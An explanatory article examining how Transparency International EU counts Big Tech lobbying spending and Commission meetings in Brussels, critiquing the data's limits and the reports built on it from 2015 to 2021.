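# Transparency International EU's counts of Big Tech lobbying in Brussels

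## Where the spending and meeting figures come from

Transparency International EU (TI EU) is the Brussels office of Transparency International, an anti-corruption network with more than 100 national chapters, 23 of them in EU member states. Since 2015 it has published figures on how much companies declare spending on EU lobbying and how often they meet senior European Commission officials. It combines the companies' own spending declarations with the Commission's published records of its meetings, then tallies the results.

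The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then amend and adopt. It also enforces competition law and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A technology company may therefore want to talk to the Commission about a draft law on data protection or copyright, or about a case against the company itself. The Commission had three antitrust cases open against Google when Cann (2017) described the company's Brussels operation in *Google*.

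TI EU has no objection to such conversations as such. Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*, TI EU's study of five technology companies, define lobbying as any direct or indirect communication with public officials, by or for an organised interest group, that aims to influence public decisions. That takes in charities and trade unions as well as companies, and TI EU too. Undue influence is narrower: influence that is opaque and disproportionate, and that leads to decisions in the private rather than the public interest. They class it as a subtle form of corruption, since it often runs through perfectly legal channels. Lobbying in the open, on their account, improves policy, because officials cannot be experts on everything. They cite a 2013 survey in which 89% of 600 European parliamentarians and officials agreed that ethical and transparent lobbying helps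 policy along. (The survey came from Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm with an obvious interest in that answer.)

A count of meetings can bear on whether access is lopsided. Whether a decision then served a private interest is another matter, and TI EU concedes as much: "access does not equal legislative impact", wrote Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*

### The Transparency Register

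The spending figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, which Parliament and the Commission launched as a joint instrument on 23 June 2011, according to the European Parliament and European Commission's *Annual Report on the operations of the Transparency Register 2012* (2012). An organisation that signs up states whose interests it represents, which EU proposals it is targeting, how many lobbyists it has in full-time equivalents, and roughly what its lobbying costs per year. The register held 7,908 organisations in June 2015, by the count in Transparency International's *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests* (2015), and 17,269 in April 2026, by that of Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*

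For most of that time, lobbyists did not have to register. In April 2014 Parliament approved a revised agreement by 646 votes to 7 but regretted that it would not make the register mandatory, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Transparency register for organisations and self-employed individuals engaged in EU policy-making* (2014). The European Parliament, Council of the European Union and European Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) introduced the word "mandatory" and brought in the Council. Under the agreement's "conditionality" principle, lobbyists must register before doing certain things, which each institution chooses for itself. Kergueno and colleagues called the new system mandatory in name only, and Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides, still describes the register as voluntary and its sanctions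 as weak.

Registrants pick a cost band rather than enter an exact sum. Cann reports that Google's band in late 2016 was €4,250,000 to €4,499,999. Kergueno and colleagues use the lower end of every band, so they would count this declaration as €4.25 million. Google's own estimate could have been up to €249,999 higher, or about 6%. The error is small and always in the same direction, so a total calculated this way is a minimum, provided the declarations are honest.

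Comparisons over time need more care because the bands changed. The grid in the 2021 agreement has a single band from €4,000,000 to €4,499,999. In a count that uses the lower end of each band, a company that spent €4.3 million both before and after the change would fall from €4.25 million to €4 million. The top band is "€10,000,000 or more", so such a count doesn't show any growth beyond €10 million.

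The dates are also imprecise, because registrants report their most recent closed financial year and some update late. A table in Kergueno's *The Über-Lobbyists* (2017) puts Google's spending at €3.5 million in 2016 and €4.25 million in 2017, but Cann dates the same amounts to 2014 and 2015. Kergueno warns in a footnote that the data "can reflect prior financial years", but anyone who compares the table with a calendar of EU legislation will place Google's increase in spending about two years too late.

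The spending figures also depend on what counts as a lobbying cost. In April 2015 the British technology news site The Register (2015) pointed out that Google's declaration left out money spent on ongoing disputes, and said the real figure was probably much higher. The 2021 agreement similarly excludes legal advice on compliance, the defence of clients in administrative proceedings, and submissions by a party to such proceedings. For a company with three antitrust cases running, these exclusions could cover a large part of what it spends on dealing with the Commission.

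### How good the declarations are

Daniel Freund, then a policy officer at TI EU, said in CIO's *Google, Microsoft among biggest IT industry lobbyists at European Commission* (2015) that "about one third of the declarations in the register are completely meaningless". Some organisations under-reported and others over-reported, often because they did not understand what to enter. Transparency International found registrants that claimed to spend more than €100 million a year on EU lobbying, or to have tens of thousands of lobbyists. CIO singled out ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, which declared a €10 million budget, two lobbyists and no meetings with top officials.

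Freund found the declarations of Google and Microsoft believable. For a ranking of technology companies, this matters more than the reliability of the average entry, because a few large declarations make up most of the total. However, he judged only whether the figures were plausible and did not check them against the companies' accounts.

The official checks are harder to interpret than the figure usually quoted from them suggests. Kergueno and colleagues report that of 4,559 quality checks in 2019 "only 53.6%" had a satisfactory result. Their source, the European Parliament and European Commission's *Rapport annuel sur le fonctionnement du registre de transparence 2019*, introduces the same percentage with "pas moins de" ("no less than"). The register's secretariat, with the equivalent of about six full-time staff, passed 2,444 entries and contacted the other 2,115 registrants. It then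 removed 1,046 of them, 989 corrected their entries, and 80 checks were still open at the end of the year. An entry could be removed for inconsistent data, but also because it was a duplicate, had missed an update or was ineligible. The 4,559 were not a random sample, because the secretariat checks every new registration and, among the older ones, looked for entries that needed work. So 46.4% is the failure rate among new and suspect entries, and the rate for the whole register may well have been lower. It also doesn't show how many cost figures were wrong.

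### The meeting lists

The other half of TI EU's material dates from the start of Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014) requires Commissioners to publish the meetings that they and their cabinets (their private offices of political advisers) hold with lobbyists. A second decision of the same date requires Directors-General, who head the Commission's departments, to publish theirs. Both applied from 1 December 2014 and require the date, place, host, organisation and subject to be published online within two weeks of a meeting.

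The duty to publish lobby meetings originally covered only the top 1% of EU officials, by Transparency International's estimate. Kergueno counted some 1,100 more people when the Commission extended the duty to all managers in December 2024. Subtracting them from his 2026 total of a little over 1,400 leaves roughly 300 in the original group.

The definition of a meeting is also narrow, covering only bilateral encounters, arranged by either side, about making or carrying out EU policy. It excludes spontaneous and purely social encounters, as well as those that form part of an administrative procedure, which would seem to include competition cases. The Commission may also withhold an entry to protect an investigation or sensitive commercial information. Yet CIO found the antitrust investigation of Google among the listed subjects of the company's meetings.

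The lists are also only as complete as the hosts make them. Freund told CIO that Günther Oettinger, then Commissioner for the digital economy, entered 70 meetings on the evening before TI EU opened its database to the public; Oettinger's total at that point was 115. Such late entries may be why TI EU's release counted 29 meetings for Google and CIO reported 32 a day later.

### How Integrity Watch EU counts

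TI EU combines this data on its website, Integrity Watch EU. The site opened in October 2014 with a tool on the outside incomes of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). In June 2015 TI EU added the lobbying data, linking the Commission's meetings to register entries for the first time. These senior officials may only meet registered lobbyists, so every organisation on a meeting list should have a register entry. TI EU can therefore compare an organisation's meetings with its budget, staff and category. Users can sort the meetings by host, portfolio or organisation on the site's *Commission Meetings* page. All the data is self-reported, according to the site, and TI EU takes no responsibility for errors in the originals.

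The database counts each organisation at a meeting separately. If Google, Microsoft and Apple jointly meet a member of a Commissioner's cabinet, the database records three meetings, one for each company. Kergueno explains that the purpose is to measure each organisation's access. The method is right for ranking companies, because Google had access regardless of who else attended. It is misleading only if someone treats the total number of entries as the number of meetings officials held with lobbyists.

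Counting meetings by organisation also affects shares. Transparency International noted in 2015 that NGOs often see Commissioners at large roundtables. If a Commissioner gives one company an hour alone and ten NGOs an hour around a table, this method credits NGOs with ten of the eleven meetings, although they had half of the Commissioner's time. To the extent that NGOs come in groups more often than companies, the corporate shares that TI EU publishes understate companies' share of officials' time.

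Counts by type of official also overlap. *Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* (Kergueno, 2022) lists 10,437 meetings attended by cabinet members, 3,474 by Commissioners and 1,767 by Directors-General. These add up to 15,678, more than the stated total of 14,397, presumably because a Commissioner and a cabinet member often attend the same meeting.

"Corporate" in TI EU's usage covers both companies and business associations, but organisations choose their own label in the register. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual gathering in Davos, counts as an NGO, to Kergueno's evident annoyance. Subject areas have often followed the portfolio of whoever hosted the meeting. Kergueno and colleagues treat the Single Market portfolio as one of three in charge of digital policy, so a meeting there about car parts would be counted as digital.

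### What the figures leave out

Before December 2024, the largest gap in the meeting records was staff below Director-General, including the officials who draft the laws. The 2015 release gives the example of the team negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, which published nothing. Belga's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions* reports that lobbyists did not have to register to meet such staff. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, criticised the institutions for requiring registration only for certain activities and for meetings with top-ranking staff.

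Lobby meetings with Parliament and the Council are even harder to track. From 2019, Parliament required only committee chairs and the members steering a particular bill to publish their meetings, and only those about that bill. It has since extended the duty to all MEPs and their assistants, but they do not always use an organisation's registered name (TI EU can be listed as "TI Europe"), so Kergueno cannot reliably match their meetings to the register. The Council had no disclosure obligation when Kergueno and colleagues wrote in 2021.

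Companies also lobby through trade associations, consultancies and law firms. Microsoft and Facebook belonged to BusinessEurope, the employers' federation with the most meetings in 2015, but BusinessEurope's meetings are not counted for either company. Under the 2021 agreement, what a company does exclusively on behalf of an association counts as the association's activity. Consultancies must name their clients and report what each one pays, again in bands, but this information is missing for consultancies that don't register. In 2015 Transparency International found that 14 of the world's 20 biggest law firms had Brussels offices but were not on the register. Eleven of those 14 had registered as lobbyists in Washington, where the law required it.

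### TI EU and LobbyFacts

Two other watchdogs work from the same records, and their totals are easy to mistake for TI EU's. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels research and campaign group, and the German organisation LobbyControl run LobbyFacts, a database that copies the register and the Commission's meeting lists much as Integrity Watch EU does. It also keeps old register entries, dating back to February 2012, that the official site no longer shows. TI EU took the spending table in Kergueno's 2017 article from LobbyFacts.

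Any false declaration ends up in both groups' figures, so similar totals don't independently confirm each other. When the totals differ, it is usually because the groups chose different companies or retrieved the data on different dates. TI EU's 2017 article covered two dozen Silicon Valley firms and its 2021 study covered five companies, while a LobbyFacts analysis that Corporate Europe Observatory publicised covered the biggest declared spenders in any industry.

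The groups are also funded differently. CEO accepts no money from the EU, governments or corporations, according to LobbyFacts. Foundations provide most of TI EU's funding for Integrity Watch EU, but past funders include the Commission's Internal Security Fund. The 2021 study discloses that TI EU's director at the time, Michiel van Hulten, had once consulted for big technology clients.

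## Counts under the Juncker Commission, 2014 to 2019

TI EU published four analyses of the meeting lists during Juncker's term. The two from 2015 covered lobbying of every kind. The other two, from May 2017 and December 2018, were about technology companies.

### The two counts of 2015

The first analysis came out on 24 June 2015, together with the database. Transparency International counted 4,318 meetings since the previous December. More than 75% were with companies and business associations, 18% with NGOs, 4% with think tanks and 2% with local authorities. Most organisations on the register also represented corporate interests (4,879 of 7,908, or 62%), but the corporate share of meetings was at least 13 percentage points higher.

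Google had 29 meetings, more than any other company. Among other organisations, BusinessEurope had 42 and the conservation group WWF also had 29. Reuters' *Google, GE get the most face time when lobbying the EU* (Fioretti, 2015) noted that Google was the subject of two antitrust cases at the time. The Register's *Google meets more EU apparatchiks than anyone else in Brussels* also gave Google's total as 29. The IDG news agency, whose report CIO ran, gave 32, and IAPP's *Numbers indicate Google tops EC lobbying efforts* repeated that figure. IDG evidently took its number from the live database, which had grown since TI EU wrote the press release.

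On the same day, ALTER-EU, a coalition of lobbying watchdogs, published its own study, *Who is meeting whom?* (Flues and Bouchra, 2015). It also arrived at 75%, but it used TI EU's database, so it does not independently confirm the figure. More usefully, Flues and Bouchra compared the lobby lists with the Commissioners' published agendas. For almost every Commissioner, they found apparent lobby meetings in the agenda that were missing from the list.

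TI EU published its second analysis, *Lobby meetings of the European Commission* (2015), on 1 December, covering the first full year. According to the text on the Greek news site Energia.gr, the number of meetings had passed 7,000 and the corporate share was still 75%. Google had met senior officials about once a week. Miguel Arias Cañete, the Commissioner for climate and energy, had held the most meetings, 212. But TI EU most sharply criticised Günther Oettinger, the German Commissioner for the digital economy, because 93% of his meetings were with companies and their representatives.

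### Oettinger's list

Oettinger's record was in dispute before TI EU published anything. Gerloff (2015), in *Oettinger has a transparency problem*, noticed in June that the Commission's website showed no meetings for him after 20 February and none for his cabinet after 25 March. Gerloff worked for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that users may freely study and change. Kirsten Fiedler, writing from the address of the German news site netzpolitik.org, formally requested the full list, and the Commission's digital department agreed some weeks later to send it (correspondence in Fiedler 2015, *List of meetings of Commissioner Oettinger and his Cabinet with stakeholders*). By then Oettinger had logged his 70 late meetings, on the night before the database opened.

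Oettinger's 70 late entries seem to have come too late for TI EU's press release. TI EU reported that he had met civil society groups twice, and that such meetings made up between 4% and 8% of the total for each of the three Commissioners it was criticising. Two meetings are about 4% of the 45 on Oettinger's list without the late entries, but less than 2% of the full 115, so the release made his list look more balanced than it was. The Register seems to have garbled the 4% figure, reporting that about 4% of all 366 meetings in the digital economy portfolio were with non-corporate lobbyists.

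Later figures for Oettinger's corporate share vary. FSFE's *Lots of attention for Oettinger's transparency problem* reports that the news magazine Spiegel Online calculated 90% in June 2015, counting consultancies and law firms as corporate. TI EU's figure was 93% that December, "almost 90%" in January 2017 and 83% in May 2017. TI EU didn't explain the last drop, but Oettinger had by then moved to the budget portfolio and may have had different visitors. Kergueno wrote in May 2017 that Oettinger stood out among his peers at 83%. But the same article put the corporate share of all digital meetings at 82%, so Oettinger was typical of his field by that measure.

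It is also doubtful that American technology companies had captured Oettinger. Freund told CIO that he seemed to take advice "almost exclusively from the big tech companies", but in Spiegel Online's figures, seven of the ten organisations he met most were telecoms companies. Most of these opposed net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike, which often put them at odds with companies like Google. According to TI EU's own December report, Oettinger had met Deutsche Telekom more often than almost all of civil society put together.

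In August 2015 Oettinger met the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now and said that more such meetings would follow, according to Agence Europe's *Oettinger meets net freedom activists* (2015). The criticism continued. When Juncker gave him responsibility for the budget and the Commission's staff, TI EU and nine other organisations asked Parliament to oppose the move. Their letter, which Bendel published as *Open letter to the European Parliament on Oettinger hearing* (2017), objected first to racist, sexist and homophobic remarks by Oettinger, and then to his corporate share, the highest of any Commissioner. At the hearing he proposed clarifying "grey areas" in the definition of lobbying and in the reporting rules. In *Free Pass?* (2017), Bendel took this as a sign that he did not understand the problem.

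### The Silicon Valley table of May 2017

For the third analysis, Kergueno picked 24 companies from the register that were based in Silicon Valley and less than 40 years old. He applied these criteria loosely and included TripAdvisor, which is based in Massachusetts. He reported that the companies' combined spending had grown by 278% since 2014, and Google's by 240%, to €4.25 million. Google had held 142 high-level meetings in two and a half years, and Microsoft had held 72. Airbnb and Uber accounted for a quarter of all the Commission's meetings on the "sharing economy".

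The growth figures depend on the starting point. Kergueno's table has Google at €1.25 million in both 2014 and 2015. But Transparency International itself had put Google's budget at about €3.5 million in June 2015, and Fioretti had reported €3.5 to €3.8 million as the company's spending in 2014. A later Reuters story, published in Fortune's *Tech Giants Are Snapping Up Brussels Lobbyists as the EU Gets Tough* (2016), sets out which amount belongs to which year:

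| Google's declared spending (lower end) | Year of the spending, from Fortune | Year in the table by Kergueno |
|---|---|---|
| €1.25 million | 2013 | 2014 and 2015 |
| €3.5 million | 2014 | 2016 |
| €4.25 million | 2015 | 2017 |

The shift has two causes, both described in the table's footnote. The data lag in time, and Kergueno carried a company's old figure forward if it had not filed a notable update. Google's declaration for 2014 was public by late April 2015, so the table's 2015 figure must come from before then. Its declaration for 2015 appeared on 30 August 2016, too late for the 2016 column.

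Google's declared spending rose by 240% between 2013 and 2015, but by about 21% from 2014, when it spent €3.5 million. Because Google declares its spending as a range, the true increase from 2014 could be anywhere from 6% to 29%.

Of the extra €3 million, €2.25 million came in 2014, and the Juncker Commission took office only that November. Fortune linked the increase to the arrival of Margrethe Vestager, Juncker's competition Commissioner, but Google had probably spent most of the money before she started. According to The Register's *Google officially doubles EU lobbying* (2015), Google spent much of 2014 trying to settle its antitrust case with her predecessor, Joaquín Almunia. But it did not have to declare the cost of those talks, so they can't directly explain the higher figure.

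The baselines for Apple and eBay are doubtful, as Google's is. In April 2015 The Register found Apple declaring at least €700,000 and eBay at least €400,000. Kergueno's table lists them at €400,000 and €200,000 for 2014, which makes both appear to double by 2017. Measured from the April 2015 figures, Apple's spending grew by 14% and eBay's did not grow. Facebook's starting figure of €400,000 matches the one from April 2015, so its 150% increase stands.

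The 278% increase for the whole group has another weakness, because only ten of the 24 companies have a figure for 2014. Spending by those ten rose 158%, from €3.55 million to €9.15 million. The rest of the growth comes from companies whose first figures are for later years, some of which may have lobbied earlier without registering. The ten companies' increase is 45% if the April 2015 declarations of Google, Apple and eBay are used as the starting point.

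Kergueno's text also gives the group's current spending as €15.3 million a year, while the total in his table is €13,597,017. He calculated the 278% from the lower number and did not explain the €1.7 million gap. The table's total is also too high by exactly €2,017, presumably because a spreadsheet added the column heading, 2017, to the amounts below it. The error is too small to matter, but it suggests that nobody checked the table very closely.

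The Times reported on Google's lobbying the following month, just after the Commission had fined the company €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Connelly (2017) drew on The Times for *Google spends €4.25m on lobbying Brussels amidst EU investigations*, an article in the marketing magazine The Drum. Connelly wrote that Google spent the €4.25 million "last year", but the figure was for 2015. Connelly also cited TI EU's research on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between public office and lobbying. TI EU had found that half of Google's registered lobbyists used to work for the EU, but Connelly reported this as more than half of the company's "most senior" EU lobbyists.

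### Digital policy in December 2018

The last of the four analyses, Kergueno's *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley* (2018), used a broader base, all 4,342 meetings in the Commission's two digital portfolios from November 2014 to November 2018. These made up 18% of all published lobby meetings, which implies a total of about 24,000. Kergueno called internet regulation the top lobbying issue in Brussels, but he counted the two digital portfolios together and the other portfolios separately. In June 2015, the digital economy portfolio alone had ranked third, behind the portfolios for climate and energy and for jobs and growth.

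About 82% of the digital meetings were with corporate interests. Oluwole reports in *Commission Lobby Transparency*, another ALTER-EU article, that the share for the Commission as a whole was a little over 71% at the end of 2016. Civil society's share of the digital meetings rose only from 7% to 10% over the four years.

Kergueno also found that companies lobbied more directly on digital policy than on other subjects. In most fields, a European trade association does much of the lobbying, since officials can more easily meet the car industry's association, for example, than each manufacturer. Only four of the 20 organisations with the most meetings on digital policy were trade associations, and the only NGO was the consumer organisation BEUC. The list also included Google, Vodafone, Microsoft, Facebook and Snap.

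The share of non-EU companies in this top 20 rose from 25% to 50%. That is five more companies, and a few meetings can decide which company comes 20th or 21st, so the exact percentages don't mean much. An increase is plausible, and Kergueno offered several explanations for it. Europe had produced no technology giant in those years (Spotify was the only European technology company on the list), and European companies may have preferred to lobby their national governments. He also thought money played a part, because big technology companies' lobby spending had "tripled in the last four years". He linked that claim to the 2017 article, which has baseline problems.

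The total of 4,342 is hard to reconcile with TI EU's later work. Kergueno and colleagues reported 3,363 digital meetings for the whole of Juncker's term, which is fewer meetings over a longer period. They must have defined digital policy differently or counted differently, so the two totals don't show a trend.

### Does money buy meetings?

Kergueno's remark about money is similar to what Freund told reporters in June 2015, that the first six months of data suggested "a strong link" between how much an organisation spends and how many meetings it gets.

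The press release that quoted him also listed the 14 organisations with the most meetings. Among them, budget and number of meetings were only weakly correlated, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. WWF had as many meetings as Google on less than a third of the budget. Airbus and the chemical industry's association, CEFIC, each had 25 meetings, though Airbus declared a budget of €400,000 and CEFIC €10.1 million. Exxon Mobil and Shell, two of the three companies with the largest declared budgets, aren't on the list.

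However, a list of the most successful lobbyists is not a fair test of Freund's claim, because it leaves out organisations with few or no meetings, and 80% of registered organisations had none. Many of those have tiny budgets, and one part-time lobbyist could hardly meet a Commissioner's staff every week. The link between money and meetings may well be strong across the whole register, but extra money seems to matter much less among organisations that can already afford a proper Brussels office.

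A larger declared lobbying budget did not always mean more meetings. In June 2015 Microsoft declared €4.5 million and had 20 meetings, while Google declared €3.5 million and had 32. By May 2017 they declared the same amount, and Google had almost twice as many meetings. Google's lead then stopped growing. LobbyControl's *Die 15 Akteure mit den meisten Treffen mit der EU-Kommission* (2018) lists 165 meetings for Google and 94 for Microsoft by the end of January 2018, 23 and 22 more than in TI EU's count of the previous May. The two counts come from different databases, so the differences are approximate. Uber is a more extreme case. It had 50 meetings by May 2017, the fourth-highest number on Kergueno's list, with a declared budget of €400,000, up from €50,000 the year before.

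A company's legal position may explain its number of meetings better than its budget does. Google had three antitrust cases open by the end of 2016. General Electric, which had 26 meetings in the first half of 2015, was seeking approval to buy the power business of the French company Alstom. Uber wanted the Commission to open up national taxi markets. Companies in such positions have reasons both to spend more and to ask for more meetings, so spending and meetings would rise together even if money bought no access. The rules do not require publication of meetings that are part of a formal case, but a company under investigation has many other matters to discuss.

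An unusually wide range of laws also affects Google's business. Kergueno found that the company had met officials from nearly every portfolio, including agriculture and humanitarian aid. The subjects that The Register found in the 2015 lists included terrorist propaganda online and help for food companies that wanted to sell over the internet. Some of this breadth was surely Google's own choice. The lists don't have to state who asked for a meeting, so readers can't tell how often officials invited the company. None of the four analyses tried to separate these explanations.

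### How Google and the Commission responded

Google did not dispute the numbers. A spokesman told Fioretti in June 2015 that the company wanted "to do a better job of listening to Europe's concerns" and explaining its business. Google had written to Oettinger in October 2014 that it needed to "engage more deeply in Europe, especially in Brussels", according to a press investigation republished by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog. In September 2016 another spokesman said that European politicians had "many questions for Google" and that its 14 lobbying staff were there to provide information, according to Fortune.

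The Commission does not seem to have answered any of the four analyses directly, and the reports by Reuters, IDG and The Register include no reply from it. It did respond to a similar count by Corporate Europe Observatory. In The Guardian's *Big energy has 'privileged access' to top EU climate officals, claim campaigners* (2015), sources close to Cañete disputed the finding that 94% of his meetings were with business. They said he had held five group meetings with NGOs, of which his calendar showed two, and had given civil society five group briefings at a UN climate summit, which would lower the figure to about 83%. His cabinet had listed 171 meetings with business and nine with NGOs. Commission sources said cabinet members talked to NGOs two or three times a week, in conversations so mundane that they might go unrecorded. If so, the published lists overstated the corporate share in this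 portfolio, though even at 83% most of Cañete's meetings were with business.

In July 2016 the Commission's First Vice-President, Frans Timmermans, gave its fullest defence of the system in an answer to the Irish MEP Matt Carthy, reproduced in *European Parliament - Matt Carthy's Question & Answer* (2016). Timmermans wrote that the Commission had no specific system for monitoring whether its officials followed the rules, because publication allowed interested groups, journalists and citizens to check. He also rejected extending the reporting duty to all staff, saying the extra paperwork would outweigh the benefit.

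That left the checking to groups such as TI EU, which could only work with what officials chose to enter. In November 2016 the Commission maintained that Oettinger's flight on a lobbyist's private jet was not a meeting under its rules, according to EUobserver's *Oettinger flight was not a meeting, commission says*. A month later Oluwole went through that year's lists and found that the Commission's Secretary-General had not published a meeting he had held two months earlier with ALTER-EU and Transparency International to discuss an ethics scandal. Both groups could confirm the meeting from their own diaries.

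## The 2021 report on five companies and its reception

Ursula von der Leyen's Commission took office on 1 December 2019. According to *100 days of Commission lobbying* (Kergueno, 2020), it had published records of just over 1,400 high-level meetings by 9 March 2020, compared with 1,539 in Juncker's first 100 days. The share held with NGOs had risen from 18% to 27%, but New Statesman later noted, citing TI EU's count, that corporations still had more than twice as many meetings as NGOs.

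Nearly a fifth of the meetings were about the European Green Deal, the new Commission's climate programme, and only 117, or 8%, were about digital policy. Google had six of those, more than anyone else. Google, Microsoft and Facebook also had the most meetings across all subjects. Kergueno found this predictable because the Commission was about to step up regulation of the digital economy.

The European Commission proposed two laws on 15 December 2020. The Digital Services Act would update platforms' responsibilities for illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act would ban the largest platforms from practices such as ranking their own products first. On 25 February 2021, Transparency International EU published *Deep Pockets, Open Doors*, its study of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

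### Spending and access

Google declared €5.75 million a year, more than any other company. Kergueno and colleagues put its increase since December 2014 at 360%, but Fortune reported that Google spent €3.5 million in 2014, which would make the increase 64%. In TI EU's figures, Apple's budget grew from €400,000 to €2 million. Microsoft's grew by only 17% because the company was already one of the biggest spenders in 2014. Kergueno and colleagues attribute its high early spending to the fact that it was the first big technology company to face the EU's antitrust rules.

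The 2021 report describes a "meteoric rise" in the industry's spending but doesn't mention that Google's had recently fallen. *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), published five months earlier by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives Google's 2018 spending as at least €8 million, so Google's later figure of €5.75 million was a drop of more than a quarter.

During Juncker's term Google had 212 high-level meetings, Microsoft 112, Facebook 109, Amazon 60 and Apple 46. Apple had the fewest although its budget had quintupled, which fits poorly with the idea that spending more brings more access. Vitor Teixeira, a co-author of the study, was less cautious in an interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, which El American ran in January 2021. "The more money a multinational has, the more meetings it can hold," he said.

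Digital policy was the most lobbied area of Juncker's term, with 3,363 meetings, 84% of them with corporate interests. Under von der Leyen the corporate share fell to 75% of 1,212 meetings. Most of this fall may be due to one Commissioner, Věra Jourová. Her Values and Transparency portfolio accounted for 209 of the 1,212 meetings, only 113 of which concerned subjects such as disinformation and artificial intelligence. Kergueno and colleagues put the corporate share in her portfolio at 44%. If that applies to all 209 meetings (their wording is a little ambiguous), the share in the other two digital portfolios was about 81%. Those portfolios were held by Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, who were responsible for the new platform laws.

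The 1,212 meetings were nearly 20% of the Commission's total, compared with 8% in the March 2020 count. Kergueno seems to have sorted the earlier meetings by subject, while the later figure covers all meetings in three portfolios, so the two percentages can't be used to measure how much digital lobbying grew.

### Associations, think tanks and consultancies

The five companies also declared that they belonged to 66 other organisations, mostly trade associations and think tanks. About half of these had at least two of the five as members. Together the 66 had 1,152 high-level meetings under Juncker, and 40% of those, or roughly 460, concerned the digital single market, his programme of common rules for the online economy. The companies themselves had about 80 meetings on the subject, 15% of their total, so the organisations had nearly six times as many.

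It is unclear how many of the 460 served the five companies. The 66 organisations include Danish Energy and SolarPower Europe, which also represent many other members. Kergueno and colleagues caution that connected organisations may not take similar positions on digital policy, and that companies did not have to disclose whether they gave an organisation money or were only members.

The more telling cases are organisations that spent a lot of time on technology without specialising in it. A quarter of the meetings held by the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU under Juncker were about the digital single market. For the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, digital affairs accounted for 22% of meetings under Juncker and 43% under von der Leyen. For the 66 as a group, the share fell to 24% under von der Leyen, perhaps because there were few bills to discuss so early in the term.

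Twenty-six consultancies and law firms also declared that they received between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year from the five companies to lobby for them. According to Pearson (2021), in *Transparency International EU report on big tech lobbying in Brussels*, this money is not automatically included in the companies' in-house totals. Some of it may be, so adding the two amounts could count some spending twice.

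### Parliament, national capitals and former officials

The five companies appear much less often in the European Parliament's records. Since July 2019, MEPs had published 12,794 lobby meetings, only 153 with the five. Google had 50, Facebook 40, Microsoft 28, Apple 18 and Amazon 17. But 52% of MEPs had published no meetings, and Kergueno and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about how intensively the companies lobbied Parliament.

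Kergueno and colleagues also looked at national registers, because each government helps decide the Council's position. In France, the five companies declared lobbying spending of €3.6 million a year, 227% more than in 2017, and about a quarter of their 99 declared lobbying activities concerned EU policy. In Ireland, where Google, Facebook and Apple have their European headquarters, 36% of the companies' 235 quarterly returns mentioned EU policy, as did 54% of Google's. Kergueno and colleagues conclude that the companies used Ireland as a "lobbying gateway to Brussels". That description fits Google better than Amazon, which mentioned EU policy in 18% of its returns.

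The section on the "revolving door" mostly concerns Facebook. Aura Salla had left the Commission's in-house think tank to become the company's head of EU affairs. Of the five Facebook employees with lobby passes to the Parliament, three had worked in EU institutions until just before they joined. Pearson's press release calls these five the company's "registered lobbyists". This makes the proportion sound larger than it was, since Facebook's register entry a few months later listed the equivalent of 14 full-time lobbyists.

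Salla is now an MEP. In February 2026 Parliament's industry committee put her in charge of its work on the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU data rules. TI EU and six other organisations asked the committee to withdraw the appointment in a letter, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

Most of TI EU's 2021 recommendations responded to gaps in its data. It wanted everyone involved in EU policy-making to meet only registered lobbyists, to log calls and online meetings as well as in-person ones, and to publish all these records on one searchable platform. It also wanted national registers to make lobbying on EU policy easier to spot. TI EU asked officials to seek a better balance among the lobbyists they meet, and called for an independent ethics body to police conflicts of interest.

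### Checking the report against itself

Kergueno and colleagues write that Google "took the top spot as Brussels' most prolific lobby group" in the Juncker years. But their chart, which covers both Commissions, puts BusinessEurope first with 267 meetings and Google second with 239. Google had 212 meetings under Juncker, which leaves 27 under von der Leyen. It could have led under Juncker only if BusinessEurope had at least 56 meetings under von der Leyen, more than twice Google's number. This is possible but unlikely. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also ranked BusinessEurope ahead of Google in September 2020. Google clearly led among individual companies, with Airbus next at 208 meetings.

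The stated end date of the Commission data, 1 February 2020, cannot be right, because the report counts meetings about COVID-19 throughout 2020. It also counts 1,212 digital meetings as nearly 20% of the total, which implies about 6,000 meetings under von der Leyen. The Commission had published only about 1,400 by March 2020.

The printed date is probably a typing error for 1 February 2021. An endnote gives a total of 28,986 meetings up to November 2020, while the main text gives 30,016. The extra 1,030 are about as many as the Commission would have published in the next two and a half months at the rate of its first 100 days. Taken literally, the printed date would mean that Google had its 27 meetings with the new Commission in two months, when it probably took fourteen.

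### The New York Times and the €19 million

TI EU's spending figures had reached a much larger audience before the study came out, through a New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Matina Stevis-Gridneff, *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators*. It appeared on 14 December 2020, the day before the Commission proposed its two laws. They cited Transparency International for the claim that the five companies had declared €19 million in the first half of 2020, and wrote that this was as much as for all of 2019 and up from €6.8 million in 2014. If so, the companies were spending twice as fast as the year before.

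The €19 million was almost certainly not a half-year figure, because a register entry gives the cost of a full financial year. It also matches the companies' spending for 2019. In September 2020, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the latest declarations and got €21 million. Four of these were for 2019, but Google's €8 million was still for 2018. Replacing it with Google's €5.75 million for 2019 gives about €19 million. EFE, which also used Integrity Watch data, gave "more than 19 million euros" as the spending for 2019. It put Google's spending for 2018 and 2019 together at nearly €14 million, which matches the sum of €8 million and €5.75 million. The New York Times therefore seems to have reported the same spending twice, once for 2019 and once for 2020.

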